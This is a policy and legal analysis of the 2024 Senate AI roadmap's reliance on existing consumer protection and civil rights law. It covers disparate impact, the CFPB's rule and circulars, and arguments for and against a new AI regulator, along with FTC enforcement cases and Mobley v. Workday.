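# The 2024 Senate AI Roadmap: Applying Existing Law to AI and Looking for Gaps

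## What the roadmap said about existing law

*Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, known as the Senate AI roadmap, is a 31-page policy document on how the US Senate should handle artificial intelligence. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published it on May 15, 2024. The group's members were the Democrats Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and Martin Heinrich, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The roadmap has no legal force, but it lists what the four senators wanted Senate committees and the executive branch to fund, study or write into law, starting with at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation.

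In May 2024 the United States had no general AI statute. A company that used an algorithm to choose tenants or approve loans was, at least in principle, subject to the same laws as one that used a clerk. The senators proposed to keep those laws, look for gaps in them, and legislate to fill any they found. The roadmap covers this approach in less than a page.

The Working Group began with three educational briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the last of them classified. Between September and December, its four senators moderated nine "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 invited experts. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, as did union presidents and civil rights leaders. The forum on "high impact uses" of AI, on November 1, had 16 participants, including the chief executive of the online lender Upstart, the chief scientist of Capital One and the president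 of the National Fair Housing Alliance. According to the Working Group's summary, a number of participants testified that AI was already affecting people in areas like lending, housing and health care. They wanted developers (companies that build AI systems) and deployers (companies that use them on the public) held to existing law, and they wanted lawmakers to consider where that law might have gaps.

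The senators said they meant to complement the Senate's committees, since AI does not fit within any one committee's jurisdiction. Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, report that Schumer said earlier in May that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan", and that he expected different committees to turn the roadmap into bills. Whether anyone looked for gaps in existing law therefore depended on committees the Working Group did not control.

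### The passage on high-impact uses

The passage begins by saying that existing laws, including consumer protection and civil rights law, "need to consistently and effectively apply" to AI systems and to those who develop, deploy and use them. This sets a standard, but the senators did not say how far current practice met it, so readers can agree with the sentence whether they think the old laws are working well or failing.

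The senators also wrote that "black box" AI systems, whose results nobody can readily trace, may raise questions about whether the companies using them obey the law. Where US law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works, they added, the opacity of some systems "may be unacceptable". They objected to opaque systems only where a legal duty already presupposes that someone can explain the outcome.

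The senators then encouraged the relevant committees "to consider identifying any gaps" in how existing law applies to AI within their jurisdiction and, as needed, to draft legislation. The request is mild, since a committee could meet it by considering whether to look for gaps and deciding not to.

The roadmap says that under such legislation, regulators should be able to get information directly relevant to enforcing existing law. If necessary, high-risk uses should also be subject to "case-by-case requirements," for example on transparency, explainability, or testing and evaluation. The wording leaves unclear whether Congress would impose these requirements in the statute or give regulators the power to impose them. Under the second reading, existing agencies would gain new authority. Either way, the senators did not go as far as some participants in the November forum, who had suggested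 that high-impact systems in general be tested before deployment for effects on civil rights and public safety.

In a second paragraph, the senators wrote that AI uses should not violate constitutional rights, endanger the public or break antidiscrimination law, whether directly or inadvertently. They acknowledged only that "some have concerns" about disparate impact, the theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its effects. They asked committees to explore how AI may affect parts of the population differently, for better or worse. They also encouraged committees to explore whether and when an explainability requirement may be necessary, and to investigate AI in housing while "recognizing the utility of existing laws and regulations".

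The roadmap's reputation goes somewhat beyond its text. The phrase "no AI exemption", often used to sum up the existing-law approach, goes back to a 2023 joint statement by federal agencies and does not appear in the roadmap. The senators also neither proposed nor argued against an AI regulator, a new federal body with its own power to make and enforce rules for AI.

Existing law was also only part of the senators' plan. In the chapter on privacy and liability, the Working Group accepted that the varying autonomy of AI products makes it hard to assign legal responsibility, and encouraged committees to consider whether developers, deployers and end users need new or clearer liability standards. The chapter on AI risks goes further from existing law. The senators asked committees to consider a risk regime based on the capabilities of AI systems, regularly updated as research advances, and to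 develop a framework specifying "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation". No consumer protection or civil rights statute contains anything like that. The senators also supported a comprehensive federal privacy law and a report on federal laws that affect AI innovation.

### The statutes and disparate impact

Four federal statutes come up again and again in arguments about AI and existing law. None of them was written with AI in mind.

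- **The Federal Trade Commission Act** prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it against most kinds of business, though not against banks.
- **Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964** prohibits employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
- **The Fair Housing Act of 1968** prohibits discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes. Its protected grounds now also include disability and having children in the household.
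- **The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA)** applies to lending of all kinds. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists race, religion, sex, marital status and age among the grounds on which creditors may not discriminate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the main rules under it, known as Regulation B.

The three antidiscrimination statutes all forbid intentional discrimination. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can also be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. This matters for AI because a model trained on past decisions can disadvantage a group even if nobody intended it and the data don't record race or sex. For example, a postcode can act as a proxy for an applicant's wealth or race.

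The theory's legal footing varies by statute. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court has accepted it under the Fair Housing Act. Under ECOA it is disputed. Regulation B had referred to an "effects test" since 1977, but on April 22, 2026 the CFPB published a rule declaring that ECOA creates no disparate impact liability. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the agency reasoned that ECOA lacks the effects-based wording that courts have relied on in other statutes, and that the old test rested solely on legislative history. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the agency is discarding 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators.

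The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and remains in effect unless a court sets it aside. Opponents have sued, but Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, reports that they did not ask for a preliminary injunction and that briefing will run into January 2027.

### A worked example: the refused loan

Suppose that a lender's model turns down an applicant for a personal loan, and nobody at the lender can say why. A committee that took the roadmap's passage seriously would have to ask at least four things:

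1. Does the statute cover the decision?
2. Who is liable for it?
3. Can the regulator get the evidence?
4. Is the remedy adequate?

These questions are an interpretation of the passage, which does not state them. The senators' wording relates more directly to coverage and evidence than to remedies.

*Coverage.* ECOA plainly applies to the refusal. Unlike the other three statutes, it also gives the applicant a right to a statement of the specific reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) requires creditors to give specific reasons even when a complex algorithm prevents them from identifying those reasons accurately. According to a summary on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' articles, a lender may not simply tell applicants that they fell short of its internal standards or missed a qualifying score, and it may not leave out a factor that was a principal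 reason. A lender that cannot state a specific reason breaks the law by using the model. The CFPB did not explain how to extract reasons from a model, so lenders had to find a method themselves or choose a simpler model. This is probably the clearest example of what the senators had in mind when they wrote that opacity may be unacceptable.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, together with a companion, Circular 2023-03, according to the agency's *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The circular was one of 67 guidance documents the agency withdrew. The law firm Krieg DeVault describes a general rationale, which is that no one should rely on guidance that goes beyond the statute and that the agency should reissue lawful guidance only where doing so reduces compliance burdens. The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from ECOA and Regulation B, but applicants lost the regulator's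 published position that complexity is no excuse for failing to give them.

Discrimination is a separate issue from reasons. If the model refuses women more often than men because of a neutral-looking factor, federal liability has depended since July 2026 on what the loan is for. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that disparate impact remains a legal risk for many home lenders under the Fair Housing Act, but that the act doesn't cover credit cards, personal loans or most car loans. State laws may still cover them. The federal gap for personal loans exists because the CFPB changed its reading of an old statute, not because of the technology.

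*Liability.* Many lenders buy their models from another company. In Circular 2023-03, printed in the Federal Register (2024), the CFPB noted that ECOA's notice requirements apply only to creditors. The Fair Credit Reporting Act's notice duty is wider and binds "any person" who takes adverse action based on a credit report, including employers, landlords and insurers. But neither duty seems to reach a software firm that sells a model and takes no part in credit decisions, because the firm itself refuses no one. The lender is responsible for a system that it may not understand and perhaps cannot inspect. Participants in the forum on privacy and liability had raised the same difficulty about products with separate developers and deployers.

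*Evidence.* A notice of reasons covers only one applicant's refusal, so it cannot show whether the model treats similar applicants differently. Showing that takes data on many applicants and usually some access to the model. Outside home lending, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, so a regulator often has to estimate race before testing for a pattern. If the model's developer holds the relevant documentation, the regulator may need to get it from a company it does not supervise. The roadmap's sentence about access to information is most relevant here, and the case for new legislation is stronger on this question than on the other three.

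An applicant who sues under ECOA can recover actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. That may be an adequate remedy for a single wrongful refusal, if the applicant learns that it was wrongful, but it does little about a flawed model that has already processed many applications. Requiring testing before use would address that problem. The senators mentioned testing, but only "if necessary" and case by case.

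### The one gap analysis endorsed by name

For finance, the Working Group went beyond general encouragement and supported Section 3 of S. 3050, which it described as "directing a regulatory gap analysis in the financial sector". The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023* (2023), was the four senators' own. Section 3 would have given five regulators 90 days from enactment to report to the Senate and House committees responsible for banking. The regulators were the CFPB, the Federal Reserve Board, the National Credit Union Administration, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (which supervises national banks) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

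The roadmap's label is generous. The bill asks each agency for a report on "its gap in knowledge relating to artificial intelligence", which is a different thing from a gap in the law. Of the six topics it lists, two concern legal powers: what additional authority the agency might need, and where AI could create overlaps between agencies that require clarification. The other four are

- the tasks for which regulated institutions most often use AI,
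- the agency's current standards for governing and overseeing AI,
- the agency's own use of AI, with its plans for the next three years, and
- the money and other resources it needs.

An agency could answer all six questions without working through a case like the refused loan. None of them covers whether a borrower can get an explanation or whether the company that built the model is liable. Each agency would also have assessed itself, and the FTC, which enforces ECOA against many lenders that are not banks, was not among the five. The question about additional authority could still have been useful, because it would have given a regulator that could not obtain a vendor's records a formal opportunity to tell Congress.

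The Senate had backed the same reporting requirement before the forums began, adding it to its version of the annual defense bill in July 2023. DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pass AI 'Group of Four' amendments package in Senate NDAA* describes the requirement as part of a package from the four senators. The Senate passed the bill by 86 votes to 11. The *FY2024 NDAA Emerging Technology Provisions Tracker* from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, lists the requirement as Section 6096 of the Senate bill and shows no counterpart in the House bill. Negotiators from the two chambers released a compromise in December. Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2023) lists the compromise's key AI provisions, including two other parts of the senators' package: a program of rewards for finding flaws in military AI models and a study of vulnerabilities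 in military AI. It does not list the financial report, which suggests that the negotiators dropped it.

S. 3050 was introduced on October 17, 2023, and went to the Armed Services Committee, an unusual choice for a question about bank regulators. It never became law. The requirement had apparently already failed once when the Working Group endorsed Section 3 in May 2024.

The senators tried again on July 30, 2024, introducing nearly identical language as a separate bill, S. 4870, the U.S. Senate's *To require reports on artificial intelligence regulation in the financial services industry* (2024), which went to the Banking Committee. Rounds also drafted the text as an amendment to the next year's defense bill, under the title *Increasing AI Transparency in Financial Services Act*. Akin Gump's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024) does not list the amendment among the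 AI provisions in the Senate's version that autumn. The *S.4870* entry in AGORA, a Georgetown database of AI laws and bills, marks the separate bill as defunct.

Rounds returned to AI in finance in July 2025 with the U.S. Senate's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025). That bill is about innovation labs for testing AI and does not seem to include the earlier reporting requirement.

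## Arguments for and against relying on existing law

The senators gave few reasons for relying on existing law. Four federal agencies had made the official case for it a year earlier, and advocacy groups, trade associations and commentators debated the approach after the roadmap came out.

### The case for existing law

On April 25, 2023, the heads of the CFPB, the FTC, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division published the *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*. They wrote that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". The reasoning is that the statutes prohibit conduct, such as turning away a tenant because of race, whatever tool the landlord uses. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in the CFPB's press release, "There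 is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

The agencies already had examples of existing law applying to AI. The Justice Department had told a federal court that the Fair Housing Act applies to algorithm-based tenant screening. The EEOC had explained how disability law applies to hiring software. The FTC had warned that companies may break the law if they make unsubstantiated claims about AI or deploy it before taking steps to assess and reduce its risks. It had also required firms to destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected, so remedies under old statutes can sometimes target the model itself.

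The statement has limits, some of which its signatories acknowledged. It created no new rights or obligations, and nobody could enforce it. Chopra and colleagues conceded that many systems are "black boxes", sometimes even to their developers, which makes it harder to know whether a system is fair. They said existing law would cover the refused loan, but mostly left open how anyone would get the evidence to prove a violation. The statement was also a pledge by four officials, whose successors could choose other priorities.

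Free-market groups preferred existing law for a different reason. In *The Good, The Bad, and the Unanswered in Sen. Schumer's AI Roadmap*, Londoño (2024) argued that current laws already cover most of the behavior that worries policymakers, so Congress should write AI-specific law only as a last resort. He credited the senators with a similar view, which is slightly generous, since they encouraged committees to look for gaps straight away, without waiting for a law to fail.

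Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, call their version of relying on existing law "strategic forbearance". They argue that nobody knows how a general-purpose technology will develop, so the government should apply technology-neutral statutes on fraud, discrimination and product safety while it gathers evidence. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it only works if someone gathers the evidence.

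Other supporters mainly liked what the senators had left out. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected statements for the news site Tech Policy Press. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was pleased to find no call for a "one-size-fits-all federal agency". Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought the roadmap would help the United States avoid the European Union's mistakes, which in her view were neglecting innovation and adopting strict rules. She accepted that existing law was not enough for everything and that some problems may need new regulation, but wanted Congress to use guidelines and incentives where those would do.

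The senators' own argument was mostly about Congress. Because AI falls under no single committee, the Working Group left legislation to the committees that know each field and asked them to collaborate and agree on shared definitions. The same fact can support the opposite conclusion. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* argues that separate agencies acting sector by sector do not amount to a national AI policy. If one company sells similar scoring models to banks, landlords and employers, several committees and agencies are each responsible for only part of the problem.

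In September 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator who chaired a Judiciary subcommittee on technology, responded to colleagues who thought existing laws were enough. In *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, a transcript from his office, he agreed that the country has laws on airline and drug safety, but said nobody concludes from this that it can do without rules for medical devices or cars. Likewise, he said, a ban on discrimination at work does not remove the need for a ban on discrimination in voting. The comparison works well for AI products that no safety regime covers, but less well for a hiring algorithm, because the ban on workplace discrimination already applies to it.

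### Civil rights groups and the limits of existing law

Civil rights groups generally agreed that existing law applies to AI, but they complained that it is often used only after harm has occurred, and that people may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) gave the example of tenant screening. Some systems attach criminal or eviction records to the wrong person because the names are similar, and he wrote that these errors fall hardest on Black and Latino people. He wanted Congress to add several protections to existing civil rights law:

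- notice to people when AI is used in decisions about them,
- audits and assessments of algorithmic decisions,
- a duty to reduce discrimination and other harms, and to retire a system if that proves impossible,
- a way to contest the outcome, including a human alternative, and
- standards for deciding when a use is too risky to allow at all.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires companies that compile background reports to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, so the errors in his example may reflect weak enforcement as much as a gap in the law. But enforcement often starts with a complaint, and a rejected tenant who doesn't know why is unlikely to make one. That is a good argument for notice even where the underlying conduct is already illegal.

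The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had a model bill, the Online Civil Rights Act. The committee's president, Damon Hewitt, said the bill would prohibit algorithmic discrimination, establish a duty of care for using AI, require testing for bias before and after deployment, and give people a right to an explanation. It would also require companies to keep the data they use for AI private and secure. He described the senators' document as "more like a treadmill" than a roadmap because it raised civil rights issues without proposing legislation on them.

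Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the document, including two in the appendix. He thought industry would conclude from the weak language that senators worried more about deepfake advertisements against politicians than about people losing jobs, housing or loans. A word count is thin evidence, and his leaves out the senators' statement that AI should not violate antidiscrimination law. His criticism of the tone is better supported, because the senators' sentence on disparate impact is cautious.

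The senators' defenders could reply that the roadmap allows for much of what these groups wanted. It invites requirements on transparency, explainability and testing for high-risk uses. The Working Group also asked committees to consider when deployers should disclose that a product uses AI, and whether some high-impact tasks need a human in the loop. Willmary Escoto of Access Now, a digital rights group, credited the senators with moving toward bipartisan support for applying consumer protection and civil rights laws to developers and deployers. But she said in the same statement that the roadmap lacked the "necessary teeth" to prevent harm.

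Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology called for requirements on "transparency, explainability, testing and evaluation", which matches the senators' list almost word for word. She wanted Congress to advance serious proposals for these requirements, while the senators wanted committees to consider them "if necessary". They disagreed more about how urgent and binding the requirements should be than about what a good law would contain.

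### Whether studying the gaps delays action

Some critics objected to the process. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who led the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, said the nine forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic". They argued that lawmakers already had plenty of evidence and ideas, and that time to pass a bill was running out. The Hill reports that Kak told a roundtable she had read few legislative proposals in the roadmap but a lot of "send to committee to consider".

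A coalition including AI Now expanded on this the following week in a "shadow report", Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). Thirteen organizations contributed to it. They compiled 206 resources on the harms of AI and the case for regulation, and sorted them into eleven categories:

1. racial justice
2. immigration
3. AI accountability
4. labor
5. privacy and surveillance
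6. competition
7. consumers
8. democracy
9. industrial policy
10. poverty
11. climate change

The coalition noted that none of the forums had been public and that 41% of participants had ties to the technology industry. It also blamed Schumer, who as majority leader decided which bills reached the Senate floor. The coalition said he had produced one framework after another without bringing any AI bill to a vote.

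The shadow report mainly criticizes the roadmap's process and priorities. Its contributors declined to analyze the roadmap in depth, calling it "futile to engage" with the product of a process that had favored corporate interests, so they did not test its passage on existing law. Their collection shows that people had been documenting harms for years, but this doesn't establish a gap in the law, since harms may also result from poor enforcement. The coalition itself listed the four agencies' 2023 pledge to apply existing law as an example of regulators acting while Congress stalled.

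Schumer rejected the charge. "We're not deferring or delaying," he said at a press conference on the day of the release, and he called committee work the next logical step. He expected committees to produce bipartisan bills that could pass before the end of the year. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, he argued that committees do the legislating and that the Senate would move bills as they became ready. He also argued for humility, saying that Congress had a long record in health and defense but almost none in AI. More than 70 senators had attended at least one forum, which supports his claim that the forums educated the people who would have to vote.

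*The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) describes the roadmap as a way to give committees some initial considerations. Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy who had briefed the senators, criticized what they had left out in Roll Call's *Senate AI 'road map' potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*. But she doubted that they could have advanced specific legislation in an election year.

This defense fairly describes the roadmap's purpose. It is a weaker answer to the coalition's point about the Senate floor, because bills approved by committees would still need Schumer to schedule a vote. Two months later, Schumer pointed to new work on AI bills in the Commerce and Homeland Security committees in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Commending Efforts*. But he had set a deadline of the end of 2024, so the best test of his reply is how many bills became law.

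### The case for an AI regulator

A third group of critics wanted a new federal body. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, called the roadmap important but said it lacked a vision for long-term oversight. Its *Digital Regulator Proposal Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) gives two main reasons for a specialized regulator of digital platforms: enforcers often don't know the industry and its technology well enough, and laws on individual problems may go out of date or fail to cover relevant companies. The group's proposed Digital Platform Commission would be an independent agency similar to the Federal Communications Commission, with powers over competition, consumer protection and research.

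Public Knowledge saw the new body as a complement to the FTC, not an alternative to existing law. *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, 2023) had already argued for sector regulators alongside an expert AI regulator. In its response to the shadow report, Public Knowledge supported "enforcing existing laws and finding gaps", which is close to what the senators had asked for.

The AI Now Institute also argues that FTC penalties are little more than a routine expense for the largest firms. The Food and Drug Administration has more leverage because it can keep a drug off the market until the manufacturer satisfies it. A regulator with that power over AI could act before anyone was harmed, without first having to prove a violation.

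Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley made the best-known congressional proposal of this kind in September 2023. Their outline, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

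Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted individuals to be able to sue AI companies for harm, with new law where existing law was insufficient. Companies using AI for consequential decisions would have to give notice and offer human review. This would help the refused loan applicant, who would learn that AI was involved and could ask for a person to review the decision. If the oversight body treated credit models as high-risk, it could also audit the software company that built the model, which a bank regulator may be unable to do. But the outline's only example of a high-risk use is facial recognition, so it is unclear whether a credit model would need a license.

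Opponents argued that no single agency could sensibly cover every use of AI. The Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* accepts that AI involves a common core of technical knowledge and that gathering experts in one place may have some advantages. But it argues that deciding how to regulate AI in transport or policing takes knowledge of those fields, which dozens of agencies already have. It also argues that an agency responsible for all uses would become an economy-wide regulator and, in effect, a "shadow legislator". An opinion piece in The Hill in May 2023 proposed making "every agency an AI agency" instead.

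This objection is strong against a body that would regulate lending, medicine and railways alike, but weaker against one that oversees general-purpose models, because a model that can write software, give medical advice and draft contracts doesn't fit within any one agency's field. Blumenthal and Hawley's outline covers both kinds of system, so the objection applies to only part of it. Their later Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is narrower. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, it would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems before deployment to be tested for weaponization and loss-of-control risks.

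Both sides also appealed to the history of the internet. *There Is No Master Regulator for All Human Decision Making* (Center for Data Innovation, 2023) argues that existing regulators adapted to the internet, and that the United States never created a federal internet agency or required online companies to get a license. Blumenthal drew the opposite lesson from social media, where he thought Congress had waited too long and let the harms become hard to contain.

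Advocates of a new agency have not settled which industries it should cover or how it should handle overlaps with the FTC and other bodies. *New Digital Regulator Summit 2026* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) still lists both as research questions.

### Two views of catastrophic risk

Matt Mittelsteadt, a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, welcomed the roadmap's "multiple efforts to analyze and clarify existing rules" and thought parts of it could help AI spread responsibly. But he objected to its provisions on export controls and on treating some AI systems like nuclear secrets, which he considered a response to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks".

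Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the possibility of human extinction from AI seriously, reviewed the roadmap line by line in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*. He read its passage on existing law more strictly than most. If the law requires a company to explain a decision and its AI system cannot provide an explanation, he wrote, the company may not use the system. He thought companies that feared regulation should worry more about rules on discrimination and child protection than about SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable general-purpose models.

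Mowshowitz also noticed a tension among free-market supporters. He reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, was glad to see no new agency and agreed that existing law should apply to AI, but complained that the senators had not removed enough barriers in existing law. People who cite existing law as a reason to reject new laws weaken their argument when they also try to cut back existing law.

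On catastrophic risk, Mowshowitz was fairly positive. He found most of the proposals he considered important in the document, including testing before release, export controls and security mechanisms on AI chips, and wrote that it was "hard not to consider this a win". His summary somewhat overstates the text, since he lists a requirement to test frontier models, whereas the senators asked committees for a framework on when such a requirement would be warranted. He was less happy that the words "existential" and "catastrophic" appear only in the appendix, and he feared that officials would trust tests that fail to detect dangerous abilities. He also noted that the senators treated a model as dangerous only once it is released, which he accepted as true for now but thought could change.

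The Center for AI Policy, which also worked on catastrophic risk, was much harsher than Mowshowitz, who gave the senators credit for raising the right subjects. In *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), the center judged them on whether they had committed to anything and complained that the roadmap "has no destination".

### Three questions behind the disagreement

Much of the dispute depends on three questions, and the first two are largely matters of record.

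1. Do agencies enforce existing law against AI? If they bring cases and obtain useful remedies, the 2023 statement looks like a workable policy. If they don't, new duties may go unenforced as well, unless people can sue on their own behalf, as Blumenthal and Hawley proposed.
2. Do committees find and fill the gaps? Schumer's answer to the charge of delay depends on this. So does Londoño's argument, because keeping new law as a last resort is only useful if Congress passes it when the need arises.
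3. Do some risks fall under no existing statute? Lending and hiring are already regulated, whatever the weaknesses of the law. A frontier model that could help someone make a biological weapon is a harder case, because its developer may not have broken any consumer protection or civil rights law by building or releasing it. Better enforcement of those laws would not prevent the harm.

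## How existing law was enforced against AI

Federal agencies brought cases against AI companies under old statutes, as four agencies had pledged to do in 2023. But most of those cases were about false advertising, and the agencies dropped some of their more ambitious legal theories after the administration changed in January 2025. A rejected job applicant, not an agency, brought the most important discrimination case against an AI vendor.

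### Operation AI Comply

On September 25, 2024, four months after the roadmap, the FTC (2024) announced Operation AI Comply, a sweep of five cases against companies it accused of using AI hype or selling AI tools for deception. Mintz's *FTC Launches Operation AI Comply with Five Enforcement Actions Involving AI Misuse* (2024) notes that the agency relied on its existing authority over unfair or deceptive conduct.

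The best-known target was DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024) reports that the FTC accused the company of promising a human lawyer's expertise without testing to support the claim. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, according to PPC Land's *FTC launches Operation AI Comply to combat deceptive AI claims and schemes*.

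Three of the other companies, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine, sold business opportunities. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* says FTC staff called these cases "oldies but not-so-goodies". The sums were larger here. The agency alleged that Ascend alone had defrauded consumers of at least $25 million. In an August 2025 update to *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes*, Werner (2024) reported that the FTC had won permanent bans against the first two businesses and shut down the third.

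Enforcement has produced results, but only against a narrow kind of harm, sellers lying about their products. Such lies are illegal whatever the product is, and the seller's own advertisements supply much of the evidence, so the FTC does not have to examine how the AI system works. A loan applicant rejected by an AI system has no such advertisements to use as evidence.

An earlier case involved harms closer to those that worried civil rights groups. In December 2023 the FTC brought a case under the same general statute against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, accusing it of using facial recognition in its stores without reasonable safeguards. The system had hurt customers directly by wrongly matching them to suspected shoplifters. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

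### The Rytr order and its reversal

The fifth company in the sweep, Rytr, sold an AI writing assistant. According to Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, it drafted text for 43 purposes, such as emails and story plots. One of its tools drafted consumer reviews, and the FTC charged that users could produce fake reviews with that tool.

The FTC argued that Rytr's service was unfair because readers could not tell its reviews from real ones and so could not avoid being misled. It also argued that Rytr had given its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive others. The commissioners voted 3–2 for an order that, according to the National Law Review, banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* observes that the case was new because the FTC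 was holding a toolmaker directly liable for what its customers might do, which had little to do with AI.

The two Republican commissioners, Ferguson and Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, saw no reason to believe that Rytr had broken the law. The dissenters argued that Rytr itself had misrepresented nothing, and that the majority's theory would apply equally to pencils, printers and word processors. Holyoak added that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted the drafts, and that honest customers might want help writing truthful reviews.

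The order became final in December 2024. On December 22, 2025, Ferguson, by then the chair, and Mark Meador voted 2–0 to set it aside. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) notes that they were the only members left on the five-seat commission. The FTC explained that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation, and that an order not based on a violation "unduly burdens AI innovation", contrary to a January 2025 executive order and the White House's AI Action Plan. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that this was the agency's first action under the plan's instruction to review its past orders.

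The legal reason is serious, and Ferguson had given it before the 2024 election. The policy reason is a weaker guide to enforcement, because the burden on innovation does not affect whether a company broke the law. Congress had not changed the statute in between.

The FTC says it will still pursue companies that use AI to break the law or lie about what their AI can do. Mondaq's *No More Rytr's Block* concludes that toolmakers can now be liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that customers will use their product unlawfully. That is hard to prove against the developer of a general-purpose model, because such a model nearly always has lawful uses.

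### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that thousands of employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleged that its tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability, violating Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) and the Americans with Disabilities Act. He does not claim that Workday was his prospective employer (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025).

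Workday asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for Northern California let it proceed. All three statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Mobley had alleged that employers delegated to Workday's software the traditional hiring task of rejecting some applicants and recommending others, and Lin held that a company performing that task could be an agent. She distinguished software that takes part in the decision from software that mechanically applies the employer's criteria. She dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination, so the case has since depended on disparate impact.

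On May 16, 2025, Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a nationwide collective action, a group lawsuit that other applicants over 40 can choose to join. In her view, they all shared the question of whether Workday's system had a disparate impact on people over 40. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* describes her response to the company's objections. When Workday said that it does not reject applicants, Lin replied that a low score could amount to a recommendation not to hire. When it said that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, she answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Applicants had until March 7, 2026 to join.

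In January 2026, according to HR Dive, Workday argued that the ADEA protects only existing employees, not applicants, from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts have held. It added that a 2017 California decision to the contrary was no longer valid after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court ruling that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Lin disagreed. In June she also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law on behalf of applicants nationwide, because the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged misconduct at Workday's California headquarters (Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*). In July 2026 she refused to let the company take the ADEA question straight to the appeals court (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

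The case is the best evidence so far that existing law can apply to a developer as well as the deployer. But the argument relies on the word "agent" in the employment statutes, so the refused borrower would need a different argument against the firm that built the lender's model. It also depends on how much of the decision the employer hands over. A company that supplies only a general-purpose model, on which someone else builds a screening tool, is further removed from that decision.

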